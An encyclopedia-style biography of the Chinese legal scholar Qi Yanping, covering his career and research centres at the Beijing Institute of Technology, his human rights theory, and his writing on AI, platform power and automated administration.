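# Qi Yanping: Human Rights Scholar and Law Dean at the Beijing Institute of Technology

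## Career, law school leadership and research centres

Qi Yanping (齐延平) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on human rights, constitutional law and the law of artificial intelligence (AI). He is a chair professor at the law school of the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), a science and engineering university, and directs a laboratory there on the legal control of risks from intelligent technology. He came to BIT from Shandong University, in the eastern city of Jinan, where he became known for his work on human rights. He began writing about AI in 2018, around the time he changed universities. Most of the public information on his posts and honours comes from BIT, his employer.

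### From Shandong to Beijing

Qi has a doctorate in law. *齐延平 教授*, his staff profile at the Beijing Institute of Technology, lists the degree without the year or the awarding institution. The earliest dated entry in his career is as a visiting scholar at Oxford, from June 2003 to June 2004. He had already published a book, *Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (2002), with a Shandong press, and a study of Magna Carta followed in 2007.

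An undated Shandong University table of research prizes lists him under the law school, with a second prize for an article on how institutions can protect the right to development. The university's human rights centre became a national human rights base in July 2014. These bases are university centres that the Chinese authorities have authorised to teach human rights, train people in the subject and research it. The first three opened in 2011, at Nankai University, Guangzhou University and the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Beijing Review (2014) says they opened in October, while *5 more universities set up human rights centers* (Zhang, 2014) gives July. Shandong was in the second batch, with Renmin, Fudan and Wuhan universities and the Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Li Weihong, then a vice-minister of education, said at the time that universities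 urgently needed to update their human rights courses to match the government's action plan for 2012 to 2015.

Qi's connection with CUPL, a specialist law university in Beijing, is older than his connection with BIT and has changed over time. *Harmonious Human Rights* (Qi, 2007) listed him as a professor and doctoral supervisor at CUPL's Institute of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law. *Changes of Legal Scenarios in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Qi, 2018) gave two affiliations, Shandong University and CUPL. BIT now describes him as an adjunct doctoral supervisor at CUPL. In China, doctoral supervisor is a separate status that a university can grant to professors based elsewhere. Qi therefore most likely held a long second appointment at CUPL while his main post was first at Shandong and then at BIT. He may, however, have held a full post at CUPL around 2007, since the journal named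 no other university.

The 2018 paper also helps to date Qi's move to BIT. It appeared in that year's fourth issue of *Science of Law*, a journal based in Xi'an, and BIT was not among the affiliations. *北京理工大学法学院*, BIT's September 2018 guide to the law school's programmes and supervisors, lists him as a professor in the legal theory group, with jurisprudence, constitutional law and "network and intelligent technology law" as his fields. Journals often print the affiliation an author had when submitting, so he could have arrived some months before the paper appeared, suggesting a move in 2018 or slightly earlier. He remains an adjunct distinguished professor at Shandong.

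### The question of the deanship

It is much less clear whether Qi ever served as dean at BIT. The September 2018 guide names Li Shouping, a specialist in space law, as dean of the law school. Li is also listed as dean in BIT's staff profile *李寿平 教授*, which the university must have revised in 2023 or later because it includes articles from that year. BIT lists Qi's offices in detail, down to his seat on the university council and his membership of a journal's academic committee, but does not mention a deanship.

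So Qi did not arrive as dean, and Li was dean at both the start and the end of the five years that followed. Qi could have held the office only between two terms of Li's, which seems unlikely, or after Li's profile was last revised. BIT does document his leadership of research bodies attached to the law school, but the director of a centre or laboratory is responsible for one research programme rather than a whole school's staff, teaching and budget.

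### Titles, honours and national offices

Chinese academic titles can mislead foreign readers because one person can hold several at once. Chair professor (讲席教授) is a senior title that a university gives to an established scholar, and it is not an administrative post. Qi also became a second-level professor in 2010. This is the second-highest of the four grades for full professors on the national scale for academic posts. The top grade goes almost entirely to members of the national academies of science and engineering, so the second is in practice about the highest a legal scholar can reach.

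The Ministry of Education also chose him for a talent programme in 2010, and since 2012 he has received a special allowance that the State Council, China's cabinet, pays to honour experts. In 2014 the China Law Society, the official national association for legal scholars and practitioners, named him one of ten outstanding young jurists in its seventh selection, the honour that best shows his standing among lawyers. The society announced the ten winners on 21 February, along with 20 people who received nomination awards, according to Southeast University's *Professor Liu Yanhong won the title of "National Ten Outstanding Young Jurists"* (2014).

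Qi later received two honours from the state's general talent schemes. In 2019 he entered a programme for leading figures in culture and ideas, under the Communist Party's Publicity Department. In 2020 he became a "national leading talent" (国家级领军人才), a label Chinese universities apply to people in several senior state programmes. BIT does not specify which programme selected him.

His posts in learned societies involve more work. He is vice president and secretary general of the China Society of Jurisprudence, the national body for legal theory. He was already its secretary general in September 2018, when he was also secretary general of the Chinese section of the international association for legal and social philosophy. He sits on the executive council of the China Society for Human Rights Studies, which organises much of the country's academic exchange with foreigners on human rights.

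Qi is on a panel of invited consultants to the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. BIT translates his title as "executive consultant", but the Chinese word (执行) more plausibly refers to enforcement, the part of a court's work that makes losing parties pay or comply. Qi has also reviewed research proposals in law for the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder of social research, and from 2013 to 2018 he served on the Ministry of Education's steering committee for law teaching. These advisory roles give him no vote on judgments or statutes, but they put him in regular contact with the people who decide what Chinese law schools teach and which research gets money. He is also chief expert on one of the fund's major projects and has said he will focus on internet platforms for five years.

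### Law at a technical university

BIT began teaching law to undergraduates in 1994 and founded its School of Law in 2008. The school is small by Chinese standards. In 2018 it had 56 staff, including 12 full professors, with just over 300 undergraduates and about 500 master's students. It could not easily compete with the big law universities in every area of law, so it built its identity around the work of the university's engineers.

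The school calls this approach "Law + Technology". Beijing Institute of Technology's *General Information* describes courses that combine law with defence technology, AI and network technology, alongside practical training at more than 20 government units, where students have a second tutor besides their academic one. The school had earlier showcased space law, and China's national space agency placed its space law centre there in 2016. The teaching model won a first prize from the Beijing authorities in 2017, before any record of Qi on the staff, so he joined a programme that others had designed. He brought legal theory and human rights to a school whose strengths had been international, commercial and environmental law.

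In January 2025 BIT extended this approach beyond the school by signing an agreement with China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) to train people in both law and engineering. CUPL's *Creating a New Model of "Law-Engineering Integration"* (2025) presents the agreement as a new model for producing interdisciplinary graduates. Qi already held positions at both universities, though no evidence links him to the negotiations.

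Three research bodies do the school's technology-related work in areas close to Qi's own. The oldest in its present form is the Center for Intelligent Technology and Law (智能科技法律研究中心), which the law school was managing on the university's behalf in September 2018. Beijing Institute of Technology's *School of Law* groups it with the university's institutes for space law and international disputes as one of the platforms meant to help develop the school's other subjects. Qi gave the center's field as his own in 2018, but BIT names no founder or head in either account, and his role there remains uncertain.

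He directs the second body, a key laboratory of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees BIT. The laboratory studies the legal prevention and control of risks from intelligent technology (智科风险法律防控). Chinese ministries give the "key laboratory" designation to research units they want to support, and in recent years they have extended it from the natural sciences to fields such as law. One BIT account of the school lists the laboratory next to a "Lab for AI & Law", where the other account lists the Center for Intelligent Technology and Law. The laboratory may have grown out of the centre, or the two may share people. BIT gives no founding date for the laboratory.

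### The human rights centre

Much more is public about the third body, the Center for Science, Technology and Human Rights Studies. BIT set it up in March 2020, building on a human rights law centre that the law school had opened in 2008. Yang Chengming, an international lawyer, was running the older centre in 2018. BIT's *中国人权网发布北京理工大学科技人权研究中心英文信息*, an English introduction to the new centre, lists Qi as director and Yang and Xiao Junyong as his two deputies. They work under a management committee led by Zhao Changlu, an unusually senior patron for a law centre. He was then secretary of the university's Party committee, the most powerful post in a Chinese university.

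The centre had 24 professors and associate professors and 12 younger scholars. They included a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and some had helped to draft national documents or advised on legislation. The centre studies human rights law in relation to AI, big data, drones and biotechnology. It also has a political task. BIT openly says that the centre is meant to support the national human rights plan and "boost China's human rights discourse on the global stage". In December 2020, nine months after its founding, it became a national human rights base. China Daily's *Six human rights bases established* (2020) lists it among six new bases, established under a circular from the Party's Publicity Department and the Ministry of Education, that brought the total to 14. CUPL, Shandong and BIT, the three Chinese universities where Qi has held posts, each have a base, from three successive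 batches. The government's action plan for 2021 to 2025, on the website of China Services Info, provides for three more bases.

Members of the centre speak publicly about its concerns at home and abroad. Beijing Institute of Technology reported in October 2023 that Yang Kuan, one of its researchers, had addressed the United Nations Human Rights Council on the use of mercenaries. Xiao Junyong warned in Global Times' *Human rights experts hail China's benevolent, people-centered tech devt strategy* (2025) that some AI applications collect location data and browsing histories without consent, and that biased recruitment algorithms can discriminate by sex or race.

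Qi no longer leads the centre from day to day. His staff profile still lists him as director and includes papers up to a journal's fifth issue of 2022, so he probably held the post until at least that autumn. By September 2023 he was head of the centre's academic committee, with Xiao as executive director, and in December Han Xiutao was director. If BIT revised the whole profile when it added the 2022 papers, the handover took place within about twelve months. An academic committee in a Chinese research centre normally advises on the direction and quality of research, while the director manages people and projects, so Qi kept a say in the research and gave up the administration. BIT has not publicly explained the change.

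### Two seminars in 2023

Qi appeared in his new capacity at two events that year, both held by the China Society for Human Rights Studies. The first was the China-Europe seminar on human rights in Rome on 20 September, which the society held with the law faculty of Sapienza University. More than 130 people took part. According to Beijing Institute of Technology's *Prof Qi Yanping and Prof Xiao Junzhong of the School of Law*, Qi gave a keynote by video link on how Chinese courts protect human rights in the digital era. Xiao travelled to Rome, spoke on the human rights values of China's Global Civilization Initiative and chaired a discussion.

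Accounts of the event differ sharply in tone. Xinhua (2023), the Chinese state news agency, described specialists and officials discussing China's path to modernisation and the diversity of human rights among civilisations. The Italian outlet Decode39, in *Chinese "human rights" seminar gets underway in Rome*, described a propaganda offensive conducted through academia and a delegation trying to redefine human rights. The two accounts are compatible, because scholars gave papers at the seminar and it was also plainly an instrument of Chinese diplomacy. The society's president, Baima Chilin, who spoke in Rome, is a former head of Tibet's regional government.

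The second event, on 4 December in Beijing, marked the 75th anniversary of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Qi's centre organised it for more than 70 officials, journalists, scholars and representatives of social organisations. Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT Science and Technology Human Rights Research Center organizes seminar* (2023), a short notice, summarises Qi's message as being that China's human rights record agrees with the declaration. The longer text of his speech, in Beijing Institute of Technology's *The Center for Sci &Tech and Human Rights Studies*, is more combative.

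Qi argued there that China has honoured the declaration's purposes, put its principles into practice and developed its institutions further. On purposes, he read the phrase "all members of the human family" as covering nations as well as individuals, so that sovereign states have dignity and equal rights of their own and Western intervention in the name of human rights breaches the declaration. On principles, he placed Western and Chinese practice at opposite ends, with the West favouring formal justice and China substantive justice, though he saw China as moving towards a balance since its economic reforms began. On institutions, he cited Article 29, on everyone's duties to the community, and contrasted Western individualism with a Chinese tradition of responsibility to others. He described the result as a "dual-track" system that upholds the interests of both the whole and the individual,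 and in which the state actively promotes rights as well as leaving courts to remedy violations.

The declaration's text gives little support for some of this. Its articles give rights to "everyone", and none gives a state dignity. Article 29 does mention duties, but its second paragraph allows governments to limit rights only by law, and solely to protect other people's rights and meet the just requirements of morality, public order and general welfare in a democratic society. In the published English version of the speech, this restriction on governments becomes an obligation on the individual. BIT said the seminar's first purpose was to implement Xi Jinping Thought on Culture, so a speaker there had little room to criticise Chinese practice.

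Han Xiutao, who spoke as the centre's director, focused more on the centre's technological subject than Qi did and was franker about problems in China. Han said that Chinese rules on AI ethics still didn't make the minimum requirements for compliance clear, that reviewers often lacked both competence and motivation, and that the companies driving innovation had little desire to take part in governing it. Qi mentioned technology only near the end, when he presented joining the whole and the individual as an answer to the new challenges that digital networks and intelligent machines pose for human rights.

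## Qi's writing on human rights

Qi's defense of the "dual-track" system in his December 2023 speech came out of some twenty years of writing, though not all of it led to that position. Before 2018 he published a good deal on limits to rulers' power. He wrote about Cicero's theory of natural law, the Greek origins of the idea of human rights, and substantive due process, the American doctrine that lets courts strike down a law for taking away a basic liberty even if the legislature followed proper procedure.

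### The early books

Qi published *Human Rights and the Rule of Law* in 2002, after China had written the rule of law into its constitution (1999) but before it added human rights (2004). In 2005 he edited a volume on the legal theory of protecting vulnerable social groups. Beijing Institute of Technology's publication list also includes an article from that year on the state's responsibility for human rights and on national human rights institutions, the official bodies that monitor the government's record in many countries. A state that takes either subject seriously has to spend money and let someone check its work, as well as leave people alone.

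Qi's 2007 study is about Magna Carta, a charter that King John of England accepted in 1215 under pressure from rebel barons. Under its best-known clause, the king could imprison a free man only by the lawful judgment of the man's equals or by the law of the land. The charter has an obvious weakness as an ancestor of human rights, since it settled a quarrel between a king and his richest subjects, and much of the English peasantry was not free. But like later rights, the clause set a definite limit on what a ruler could do to one person.

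### Harmonious human rights

Qi proposed "harmonious human rights" (和谐人权) in the law journal *The Jurist*, also in 2007. He argued that traditional thinking about human rights grows out of conflict and opposition, and so works badly in multicultural societies. He also thought that human rights were losing their critical spirit. He blamed "fundamentalists" who cling to the doctrine as it stands, people who put it to crude political use, and the technical progress of human rights jurisprudence.

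As a remedy, Qi proposed letting a Chinese tradition of harmony nurture the Western view. In the English abstract, he writes that Chinese culture expands Western-centred ideas "instead of being replaced by the latter". In the Chinese abstract, he adds that harmony extends and raises the spirit of Western values without discarding or replacing them. He expected Western ideas to outgrow their historical limits and become truly universal, and Chinese ideas to outgrow their national character and matter to the world.

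Four months before Qi's article came out, Wen (2006) reported in *Harmony important to human rights* that China was promoting harmony as a human rights concept. Over the previous two years, its leaders had called for a harmonious society, a harmonious Asia and a harmonious world. Qi had written about a crisis in the spirit of human rights the year before his article, so he was doing more than restating a slogan. But he had no control over how officials used the word, and Chinese internet users soon adopted "harmonise" as slang for "censor".

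Qi's argument also faces a historical difficulty. In *Human Rights and Traditional Culture*, Gong Renren (2016) argued that no country has a long tradition of respecting human rights. Slavery and torture were once lawful around the world, traditional cultures rested on duties, and China had no concept of rights, let alone human rights. If Gong is right, a tradition of harmony can teach people how to treat each other, but it gives nobody a claim against the group. Gong's history does help Qi in one respect, because if Western traditions had no rights either, a culture can acquire rights late and China's past is no special obstacle.

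Sun Xiangchen (2017), in *Modern Individual Rights and the "Individual" in the Confucian Tradition*, traced the danger more exactly to Confucian teaching on self-discipline. Sun thinks that this teaching has something to offer modern society, but that it repeatedly led modern Chinese intellectuals to slide from individual rights into holism, the view that the whole comes before its parts, and that the idea of individual rights never properly took root. Sun would therefore establish individual rights first, and then use Confucian self-discipline to protect society against the worst effects of individualism. On those terms, Qi's proposal works well as an addition to rights that people already hold, but it is much riskier where those rights are not yet secure.

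### An independent discipline

In articles from 2009 and 2010, Qi turned to the place of human rights law in Chinese scholarship. Their English titles sound nearly identical, but the Chinese titles differ in meaning. The 2009 title concerns the independence of human rights law as a field of study (学科独立性), while the 2010 title concerns its scholarly autonomy (学术自主性). Independence as a field is partly an administrative matter in China, where an official catalogue of disciplines shapes degree programmes and academic posts. Scholarly autonomy most naturally refers to ideas, and to whether Chinese scholars work from their own questions or borrowed ones. Qi's 2007 argument for a legal theory with a Chinese character supports that reading.

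The practical case for a separate discipline is that no established branch of law covers everything a human rights scholar needs. Someone who studies arbitrary detention, for example, needs constitutional law, criminal procedure and international treaties. But rights are enforced mostly through those branches. A Chinese judge hears a criminal case or a suit against a government office, and a specialist who knows only "human rights law" may be of little use to either side. Qi did try to reach judges directly, as chief editor of a human rights reader for them in 2012.

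The project is also hard to reconcile with his 2007 complaint that technical progress was damaging human rights, because a new discipline produces more of that progress in the form of textbooks, examinations and specialists. Autonomy from Western theory is also different from autonomy from the Chinese state, which was soon choosing the national human rights bases.

### Dignity as the basic norm

In 2018, the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Qi published two articles on the foundations of human rights. The title of one is its thesis, that human dignity is the basic norm of the declaration. "Basic norm" (基础规范) is a standard Chinese translation of *Grundnorm*, a term from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. In Kelsen's theory, every legal rule takes its validity from a higher one. A parking fine is valid because of a by-law, the by-law because of a statute, and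 the statute because of a constitution. The chain has to end somewhere, and the basic norm is the norm that lawyers must presuppose at the top.

A defender of Qi's thesis, whether or not Qi takes exactly this route, needs four premises:

1. The rights in the declaration form a system and are not a list of separate promises.
2. The rights in that system take their authority from a norm that does not depend on any of them.
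3. The declaration puts dignity in that position. Its preamble opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and under Article 1 all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.
4. No rival will do. The drafters could not agree on God or nature as the source of rights, and if the consent of states were the source, states could take the rights back.

The third premise is the weakest. The declaration mentions dignity alongside rights but does not derive one from the other. That step came in 1966, when the two international covenants on human rights recognised that rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person. Wang Xu (2016), in *The Theory of Dignity in Constitutional Law and Its Systematisation*, reads the covenants as turning dignity from a shared value into the foundation of rights. Qi's thesis therefore fits the covenants better than the declaration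 named in its title.

Dignity may also be too vague to serve as a basic norm. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, found that beyond a minimum core there is little common understanding of what dignity requires, either between countries or within them, and that its meaning often shifts over time. It therefore gives judges no shared principle for deciding cases. A follower of Kelsen could answer that a basic norm only has to make other norms valid, and that judges should decide cases using the more specific rights below it. That is a fair answer, but it means dignity offers judges very little help when two of those rights conflict.

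Chinese scholars interpret dignity in very different ways. Wang begins from a person's capacity to reflect on their life and choose it, which sounds thoroughly liberal, but finds in the dignity clause of China's constitution the Confucian ideal of the *junzi*, or cultivated person, and a picture of the state as an ethical being. In *Towards a Functional Theory of Human Rights Based on Human Dignity*, Yan Hailiang draws a much firmer conclusion, that human rights are universal rights which each person holds against the state. Yan's conception of dignity puts clear limits on a government, while the *junzi* ideal might let a government cite dignity as a reason to improve its citizens.

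### The individual and the species

Qi's other 2018 article on foundations deals with the tension between "individual orientation" (个人本位) and "species orientation" (类本位). Beijing Institute of Technology translates the second term as the German *Gattungswesen*, or "species-being", which the young Karl Marx took from the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach. The translation connects Qi's question to Marx's complaint in 1843 that the French Revolution's rights of man protected an egoist who had withdrawn from the community.

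On the individual view, people are separate, each with their own interests, and rights protect those interests from everyone else, above all from the state. The community's claims on a person come afterwards. The species view starts from what people share. In *Species, Humanity and the Origin and Basis of Human Rights*, Qiu Ben and Kang Yujie (2014) argue that people have human rights simply because they are human, and that respecting those rights begins with recognising another person as one's own kind. Rights are then grounded in common humanity and come with duties to others from the start.

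Qi's title places the idea of human rights in the tension between separateness and common humanity, and there are good reasons not to choose between them. Separateness alone does not explain why anyone should care about a stranger's rights, and common humanity alone does not explain why humanity should not sacrifice one of its members to benefit the rest. The second gap is more dangerous. Li argues in *Dignity of the Human Species, Human Rights, and Autonomy* that dignity belongs first to humanity as a whole, and that respecting it often requires limits on what individuals freely choose. Li is writing about bioethics, where most countries already accept some such limits, but in politics a government will usually be the one to decide what humanity requires.

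A species, unlike a nation, also includes foreigners, dissidents and people whom a government would rather forget, and it has no officials to speak for it. A theory that grounds rights in the species is therefore universal, which sets it apart from much official Chinese language. In a speech included in Pekingnology's *Chinese speeches on the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration* (2023), Lu Guangjin, a former head of the human rights bureau in the Party's Publicity Department, attacked countries for promoting "the so-called universalist concept of human rights".

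### The whole before the individual

In his later work Qi mostly writes about a different collective, the "whole" (全体). He came to it through foreign policy. In *Building a Human Community with a Shared Future*, a five-page book chapter, Qi (2021) presented the Chinese diplomatic slogan in the title as "a new philosophical foundation for human rights". He also presented the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad, as a way to fulfil those rights. The community in the slogan is still all of humanity, but states build it. This new foundation competes with dignity, which Qi had called the basic norm three years earlier.

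By 2022, the whole that Qi wrote about was the Chinese people. Qi (2022), in *The Generative Logic, Value Orientation and Practical Mechanisms of China's Human Rights*, set out to explain the phrase "following a Chinese path of human rights" in the report of that autumn's Communist Party congress. *The Jurist* published the article within weeks, in a special section on studying and implementing the spirit of the congress. The article came out of a project on Xi Jinping's statements about human rights, with funding from a Beijing centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought and the city's social science fund. Qi could hardly have used it to conclude that the path was a mistake, but he could decide what the phrase meant, and he used some of that freedom.

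He traced the path to three sources. In modern Chinese history, the whole came before the individual because the country first had to save itself as a nation. In Chinese culture, public matters came before private ones. In practice, China came to prefer having the whole and the individual side by side. These sources led to the two tracks he would defend in 2023. Equality is the principle where the state promotes rights for the whole population, and freedom is the principle where courts protect individuals. (The English abstract has promotion "by all", but the Chinese phrase means promotion directed at the whole.) Qi treats the tension between equality and freedom as part of the system's value. He calls its double character 二象性, the word Chinese physicists use for light being both wave and particle.

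Qi (2024), in *The Institutional Path of Contemporary Chinese Human Rights*, developed the scheme with the same funding. He now claimed to have overcome the opposition between individual and group, because the whole "vitalises, supports and strengthens" the individual and the interests of both deserve equal protection. He also assigned duties to bodies other than the state, an idea more prominent in his work on AI. Yet he still put livelihood rights, such as those to food, work and housing, first, which is hard to reconcile with equal protection when a livelihood programme conflicts with someone's liberty.

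Both articles explain China's institutions far better than they justify them. In the 2024 account, a collectivist culture set the initial limits, historical practice reinforced itself, and people's preferences settled into a stable balance. That may well be how the institutions arose, but a caste system could have the same kind of history, and that would not justify it. It is also difficult to base rights on the common good. In *The Strength and Limitation of Rights Based on Common Good*, Zhu (2018) examined the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that rights matter chiefly for what they contribute to the common good. Zhu concluded that the theory cannot justify rights to liberty, because common goods conflict with one another and do not always support the right in question.

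### A flood barrier and one householder

An invented case shows how dignity and the priority of the whole can conflict. A city is building a flood barrier that will protect 300,000 people. A woman whose house is in the way thinks the engineers have chosen the wrong route, refuses to leave and collects signatures against the plan. Flood season is four months away. The city could take her house and pay her for it, as most legal systems allow, but officials instead detain her without charge until the barrier is finished.

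If dignity is the basic norm, the officials have wronged her. She has a right to liberty because she is human, however many people the barrier protects. The city may build it, and a court may order her out of the house, but nobody may lock her up for being in the way. If the whole comes first, the officials probably haven't wronged her, because the barrier protects everyone's life and livelihood, which take priority over her freedom.

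Qi can hold both views only if the priority of the whole is a fact about China's past and no longer a rule. He gives some support for this in 2022, when he writes that the two kinds of protection came one after the other historically but now advance in parallel. His 2023 speech makes the two views harder to reconcile. In the text that Beijing Institute of Technology published, he still treated the priority of the whole as a matter of the past, calling it "the inevitable choice of historical practice", but he also said that nations have their own dignity. If the state can also claim dignity, an appeal to dignity no longer settles the householder's case.

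Parallel protection does not settle the case either, because a judge must release the householder or keep her detained. In *The Dilemma of the Priority of Rights and Its Solution*, Liu Yeshen defends the rule that rights take priority over calculations of total social benefit, which would decide the case. Liu accepts that emergencies are a serious difficulty for the rule. An approaching flood might justify moving the householder to safety, though it would not justify detaining her over a petition. Zhu, in terms closer to Qi's, derives strict protection for a right from weighing different common goods against each other. Freedom from arbitrary detention is one of those goods because every resident of the city has a stake in it, so someone who cares about the whole has a reason to release her.

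Without such a rule, the individual has a weak claim against the state. Mitchell (2023) notes in *The Emerging Chinese Model of Statist Human Rights* that China's official list of "common human values" is in order of importance. The list begins with peace and development and ends with freedom, which Qi makes the basis of judicial protection.

Qi's best reply is in the 2022 article, where Qi wrote that the institutions protecting individuals need to be made stronger and more complete so that the two sides of the system are balanced. Qi was conceding that the individual side has lagged behind, which is more striking in an article written to explain a Party document. How much these changes would help the householder depends on the courts. Chinese law already lets people sue over unlawful detention by officials, but if a statute authorised the detention, no Chinese court could set that statute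 aside as unconstitutional.

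## Qi's writing on artificial intelligence and digital law

In his work on AI, Qi writes about people who, unlike the householder in the flood barrier case, often do not know who has power over them, because that power belongs to a company and works through software. He made this argument in his 2018 paper on how AI changes the setting in which law operates, and an English version followed in March 2022.

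### From the state to the platform

Qi argues that AI strengthens non-state power, which is power over people held by bodies other than the state. A shopping platform, for example, can use AI to sort millions of customers and sellers and treat each one differently at almost no cost, which no shopkeeper could do. Qi thinks this speeds up changes in what the state does and moves the state away from the centre of political life.

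Relations between people are also changing because technology now stands between them, a pattern Qi writes as "human-technology-human". A passenger used to hail a taxi driver and agree a fare. On a ride-hailing platform, software picks the driver and sets the price, and neither the passenger nor the driver can see how. Qi argues that such relations are producing a new social structure, in which algorithms and companies help to create order alongside law and the state.

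He calls the power that grows in this setting the "Intelligent Leviathan" (智能利维坦). Thomas Hobbes used the name Leviathan in 1651 for a state that people create by submitting to one ruler in exchange for safety. Qi's Leviathan keeps turning the individual into an object, contrary to the dignity he called the basic norm of human rights that same year. Credit-scoring software, for example, treats a loan applicant as a set of numbers that predict repayment and leaves out her explanation for a missed payment. Hobbes's subjects also got protection in return for obeying, whereas most platform users have only clicked to accept terms they never read.

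Qi concludes that the major threat to freedom and rights is now horizontal, from non-state power, instead of vertical, from the state. This is the paper's boldest claim and the hardest to establish. The earlier steps give good reasons to think that horizontal power is growing, but Qi needs to compare the two kinds of power to show that it is the greater threat. For example, a platform can ruin a business by closing its account, but it can't imprison the owner as a state can.

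### Rights that people cannot use

An invented case shows the problem Qi wants to solve. Chen sells handmade shoes through a large shopping platform. In November, its fraud-detection software flags her account for "abnormal transactions", closes her shop and freezes 40,000 yuan of her money. She has a contract with the platform and a good claim to the money, but to enforce either she has to find out what triggered the flag, and the platform holds all the records. She could sue and perhaps win in eight months, long after the season when she earns most of her income.

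Chen has rights but cannot make them effective, which the English abstract calls "rights disability". Qi proposes bringing back an "obligations standard" to correct the "rights standard". A rights standard gives Chen claims that she has to bring herself, while an obligations standard starts from what the platform must do whether or not anyone complains. The platform might have to warn her before closing the shop, show her the evidence and have an employee review the case within two days. An inspector could check these steps across a million accounts, and Chen would not have to prove how the software works.

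In practice, it matters a great deal who has to act first and who pays to find out what happened, even though Chen's right against the platform is logically the same thing as the platform's duty to her.

Chinese scholars tend to associate law built on obligations, the remedy Qi proposes, with the imperial codes, which consisted largely of offences and punishments. From the late 1980s, a generation of legal theorists campaigned for a rights standard instead. Qi therefore wants the obligations standard back only "in the sense of legal technology", which most naturally means as a way of drafting rules, without implying that duties matter more than rights. This limit matters for Chen because she still needs a right to demand that the platform perform its duties. If the platform owes them only to a ministry, she can do nothing when the ministry is content to leave her shop closed.

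Qi also wants to restore a dimension of "kindness" to balance the theory that rights come first. "Kindness" probably translates 善, which can also mean "the good". Philosophers who put rights first usually hold that the law should protect people's rights without favoring any one idea of a good life. On this reading, Qi thinks the law must also take into account what a technology is good for. For example, a video app could respect all of its users' rights and still keep them watching late into the night. But somebody then has to decide what is good for the users, and in China that will usually be the state.

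### Speech, blockchains and data

In a 2019 article, Qi wrote about the state's role in protecting free speech in an algorithmic society. Traditional theories of free speech treat the state as the censor, but on a platform, ranking software can bury a post without any official taking part, and the user may have only the state to turn to.

In China, however, officials are often involved from the start. In *Public Law Reflections on the Regulation of Platform Content*, Kong Xiangwen describes how agencies that lack the technology and staff to police online speech require platforms to do it for them. The statutes are vague about which information is illegal and how thoroughly platforms must look for it, so platforms may infringe their users' rights. Increasingly strict rules may also frighten people into silence. Removing a post escapes the rules of public law because it looks like a private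 matter between a company and a customer. Kong proposes improving the duty to review content and making platforms' duty to protect basic rights explicit.

Kong's analysis makes Qi's remedy look riskier, because here the obligations themselves cause much of the harm. A platform that faces a heavy fine for leaving an illegal post up, but no penalty for taking a lawful one down, will remove too much. An obligations standard needs to make platforms' duties to users as strict as their duties to the authorities.

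In 2020 Qi wrote about the legal regulation of blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can quietly alter it. He used social systems theory, which in the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's version divides modern society into systems such as law, science and the economy. Each system works by its own distinctions. Law sorts conduct into legal and illegal, for example, while the economy deals in payments. One system can disturb another but cannot control it. Blockchain fits the theory well because a court can declare a transfer void while the ledger still records it as valid. A regulator who accepts the theory would probably concentrate on the points where the ledger connects to the rest of society, such as the exchanges where people turn tokens into money.

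Two articles followed in 2022. One, in *China Legal Science*, was on the legal control of a "digital-intelligent" (数智化) society, meaning one that uses digital data and AI together. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang, who work at Qi's old university, Shandong, cite it in *The Foundation and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China* (2024) for the view that law should move from granting rights and remedies to imposing and regulating responsibilities and obligations. If their summary is fair, Qi had become bolder since 2018, moving from using obligations to correct a system built on rights to recommending them as the law's general direction.

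Qi's other 2022 article was about rules for pricing interests in data. According to Song and Zhao, the subject became practical after a Communist Party plenum in 2019 first proposed that data should earn a share of income as a factor of production, like land or labour. Data is hard to price because buyers cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay. One person's shopping history is also worth very little alone but much more when a company combines it with those of ten million others, so it is unclear how much of the total that person should get.

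By then Qi was leading his National Social Science Fund project on the social impact and governance of internet platforms. The award dates from 2021, according to its number, 21&ZD195.

Meanwhile, Chinese scholars were debating whether the country needed a single, comprehensive AI law, and two groups had published complete drafts by 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), the editors wrote that faster legislation was becoming the mainstream view among academics, though they still disagreed about its aims and specific rules. Qi was not among the eight contributors. By June 2026 China had stepped up its research on legislation and was committed to drafting, according to *China's AI Legislation* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. A preference for obligations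 is compatible with either approach, since a legislature can put duties into one AI statute or spread them over separate laws on platforms, data and public administration.

### Automated administration

*The Digitization of Jurisprudence of Administrative Rule of Law* (Qi, 2025), published in *The Jurist* in March 2025, applies Qi's ideas to the state. It came out of the platform project, although it is about government agencies. Qi describes a move from "face-to-face" administration, in which citizens deal with an official, to "interface" administration, in which they deal with a screen. He expects technology to dominate both the powers of officials and the rights of citizens.

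In this move, agencies turn the rules they enforce into coded instructions. Technology takes over the steps between the rule and the citizen, such as observing, recording and notifying, and people leave the scene of enforcement. Qi calls the result a digital twin of administration under law.

A speeding fine illustrates all three (the driver and the figures are invented). The law sets a limit of 60 kilometres an hour and lets the police fine speeding drivers between 50 and 2,000 yuan, depending on how serious the offence is. Programmers turn that range into a table, in which driving 20 to 50 per cent over the limit carries a fine of 200 yuan. A camera measures Zhou's car at 78 kilometres an hour, which is 30 per cent over. The system reads the number plate, finds Zhou in the register of owners, looks up the amount and sends the fine to his phone without any police officer having seen the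 car.

Qi sees this loss of the personal element as consistent with the rule of law's development from subjective towards objective enforcement. He has a point, because the camera cannot take a bribe, excuse a relative or fine Zhou more heavily for being rude.

But Qi also sets limits. He argues that automation has not overturned the principle that the parties to an administrative case are human, and that the law must not let it do so. Automation also must not displace the principle that legal responsibility rests on free will. Both limits affect the speeding fine. The camera identified a car, so if Zhou's sister was driving, the system has fined the wrong person. If she was taking their father to hospital with chest pains, somebody has to ask how much choice she had, and a table that contains only speeds doesn't account for that. The limits also protect Zhou against the authorities. Because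 software has no will, it cannot be responsible for a mistaken fine, so the police must answer for it.

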